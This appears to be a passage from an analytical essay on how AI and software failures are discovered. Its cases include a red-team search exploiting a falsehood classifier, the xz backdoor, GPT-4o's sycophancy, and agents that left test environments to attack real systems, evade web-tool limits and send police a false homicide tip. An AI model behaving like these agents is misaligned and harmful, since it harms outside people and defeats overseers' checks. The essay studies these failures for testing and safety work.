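The CREAK search had the better percentages, but it had learned to write nonsense that the classifier labelled false. The classifier had been trained only on true and false claims, so it had no correct label for a sentence that makes no claim. Like the agents that filled their explanations with keywords, the search had exploited the oracle's mistakes.

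Some of those mistakes could still have been useful. Offensive text from a chatbot is also a failure, and a person reading the flagged replies could have discovered it, even though the classifier was meant to detect only falsehoods.

The comparison doesn't show that the "neither" label made the difference, because the two classifiers also learned from different statements. The researchers also had ChatGPT assign the same three labels to GPT-3's statements and trained a classifier on those. The search exploited this classifier in the same way, and the replies it elicited showed no apparent tendency to be false. ChatGPT had agreed with the human labels on only 54 percent of the statements. The additional label may have been necessary, but it was not enough without the human judgements.

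The 74 percent figure is also weak evidence of success, since it comes from the classifiers that guided the search. In validation, they recognised only 44 percent of the statements that people had labelled false and 19 percent of those labelled "neither". Their training data contained hardly any political statements. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned something general about falsehood. But a classifier is also more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar material, and a search will select for such mistakes. Some of the replies they print are too garbled to be true or false. Human labels for a random sample of the final replies would have helped decide between these explanations.

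### Did people or search make the discovery?

In the GPT-3 experiment, people chose falsehood as the failure before they saw any outputs. They realised they needed a third label by reading outputs that the sampling had helped to select. The search then turned up many flagged replies to prompts about politics, a pattern that barely appeared in the labelled data. If those replies were false, the search found a new cause of a failure that people had already defined.

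Casper and colleagues leave for future work the case where testers start with no idea what the failures might be.

The method also depends on the failure being visible in ordinary outputs. A labeller who reads 20,000 statements will probably see a problem that affects one in 1,000, but not one that affects one in ten million. A labeller who reads statements one at a time would also miss a preference hidden in lists of numbers. If a rare failure appears only in response to unusual prompts, people may miss it when they choose the labels, because the search that could produce those prompts comes later. Repeating the stages would help, because people could then read the results of one search before they define the oracle for the next.

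Searching for a new cause and using human judgement to recognise a new symptom can thus support each other. But in several well-known cases, somebody noticed the symptom without searching for it.

### Half a second in xz

In early 2024, software developer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins to some test computers were slow and used a surprising amount of processor time. SSH is the standard way to control a computer remotely, and these computers ran a development version of Debian, a Linux system. Valgrind, which checks memory use, was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, gives timings for a login attempt with a username that doesn't exist. The server took 0.299 seconds to refuse it with the earlier software and 0.807 seconds with the new version of the compression library xz.

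The extra half second came from a backdoor. Somebody had hidden its code in two compressed files that were supposedly test data for xz, and a script in the published release unpacked the code and built it into the library. SSH doesn't normally use xz, but Debian and several other systems add a feature to SSH that loads xz indirectly. When the login server started, the backdoor ran a slow search through tables of function names in memory to replace a function that checks login keys.

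A fuzzer would have been very unlikely to trigger the break-in without the private key of the backdoor's author. But the backdoor's preparations ran during ordinary logins and had symptoms anybody could measure. Freund's test login gave the correct result with and without the backdoor, and only the time it took changed.

An automatic check that flags any login taking twice as long as in the previous release would have found this, because login time had grown by a factor of 2.7. But someone would have had to choose login time as a test for a change to a compression library. The test would also have needed the right conditions, because the build script added the backdoor only to certain Linux packages, and the backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools or when a setting common in interactive sessions was present. Freund at first saw no delay when he started the server by hand.

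The errors from Valgrind complicate the story because they came from an existing, general oracle. The backdoor didn't match the memory layout in some configurations, which caused errors and crashes. The person who had added it responded with changes presented as fixes, and adjusted the hidden code in the next release. The oracle had flagged a symptom without identifying its cause, and developers received a false explanation. Freund looked further because he had seen both the errors and slow logins.

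To trace the cause, Freund recorded the program's path with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two paths separated. He was comparing runs, much as a derived oracle does, but after a person had already decided that something was wrong.

Freund's public report on 29 March 2024 came with a script by Vegard Nossum that checks whether a computer's SSH program is likely to be affected. The script was useful immediately, but it looks only for this backdoor. Finding one in another library would need a new script or a more general detector, such as ROSA.

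### A chatbot that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had four ways to check the update before release, and they gave different signals:

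- Automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might cause and on serious subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model informally, said that it felt slightly off.

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy as a class of failure, but it had not built an oracle for it into its release process. Its staff had discussed the risk, its researchers were studying related problems, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

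The trial with users was worse than having no oracle, because flattery could make the update look better on both of its measures: whether people gave a reply a thumbs-up and which of two versions they preferred. A similar signal may have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

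The expert testers came closest to finding the failure in advance. Some were concerned about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The testers look right in hindsight, but the case doesn't show how reliable such feelings are, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of those, blocking every release that made them uneasy would stop many good updates. An unexplained feeling can cover failures that no written criterion does, but nobody else can check it until someone turns it into a more specific question, such as whether the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

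By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early use and feedback. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and any of them could notice it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. The tests address the failure it had just discovered, but the second change matters more for the next unknown failure, because it lets a tester's observation block a release before an oracle exists.

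### Agents that acted outside their tests

In 2026, Anthropic read records of finished test runs and found that several AI agents had attacked or misused real computer systems. The agent's task in these tests is often to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. A scorer that checks only whether the agent retrieved the data can't detect whether the agent left the simulation to get it. The commands for attacking a real server can be identical to those for attacking a simulated one, so an oracle must also check which machine received them.

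Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes how the search began and then widened:

1. A search of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the agent might have had internet access, found three incidents.
2. In August, while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, the company noticed that this selection had left some out. Those contained a fourth incident, from January.
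3. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This selected 9.2 million.
4. Claude reviewed the selected transcripts. It identified the same four incidents again and no others that were as serious.

The fourth incident went unreported for about seven months because nobody had applied the right criterion to its transcript. The criterion could be applied later because the transcripts had been saved. If a search discards unflagged runs, they can't be checked later unless they can be repeated from saved inputs, as is often possible in fuzzing.

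The wide scan also had a two-part oracle, in which a scan for network addresses selected material and Claude could review only what it selected. This was sensible for finding attacks on outside systems, but it would not help find a failure that happened entirely inside a test.

Testers outside the company found more cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the actions affected real people and organisations.

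In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour. Models had exploited software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. Anthropic considered these much less serious than the earlier attacks and said they had minimal real-world impact.

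One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it reached one about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a culprit. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

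The instructions covered the kinds of damage that their writers had imagined, so a monitor that checked only for the listed actions might have passed this run. Whether a false tip is "destructive" is open to interpretation, but almost anyone who read the message would recognise it as a failure.

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September during the transcript review that had begun in July, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police system had marked the message as spam, so an automatic check had flagged it long before Anthropic knew, but spam filters don't send their results to the company whose model wrote the message.

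Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the two kinds of measure that followed, a classifier that watches for an agent trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is aimed at the cybersecurity incidents and would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that agent was supposed to visit real web pages.

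Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This needs no oracle, because an agent with no connection can't submit a form to the police, whether or not anyone has thought of that failure. But Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to see how agents behave on the live internet.

### Criteria and discoveries compared

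The table sorts these cases and three earlier ones by the criterion in use when the failure occurred. A general criterion covers many unrelated causes, while a specific one covers a chosen effect or subject. "New symptom" means that the system's checks at the time did not cover what went wrong, even if experts already knew about that kind of failure.

Part of the pattern follows necessarily from the strict argument, because search could find a class of failure first only where its criterion covered the symptom. The argument doesn't determine how unfamiliar the causes of those failures could be, and searches with general criteria sometimes found failures with entirely unfamiliar causes. Because the cases are famous, counting them doesn't show how often each route to discovery succeeds.

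| Case | Criterion in use | General or specific | What was new | What noticed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's rings | Losing a game | General | Cause | Search |
| Zenbleed | Two forms of one program give different results | General | Cause | Search |
| TinyGLTF | An input makes the program run a command | Specific | An instance of a known cause | Search |
| GPT-3's political statements | Falsehood, as learned from human labels | Specific | Possibly a cause | Search, after people had defined the failure |
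| Log4Shell | Crashes and other existing checks, but none for remote lookups | General | Symptom | An engineer |
| xz backdoor | Memory errors and crashes | General | Cause, and slow logins as a symptom | A developer |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Users' approval, and tests of other behaviour | Both | Symptom | Testers, vaguely, and then users |
| False police tip | A list of forbidden actions | Specific | Symptom | The police spam filter, and later a review of saved transcripts |
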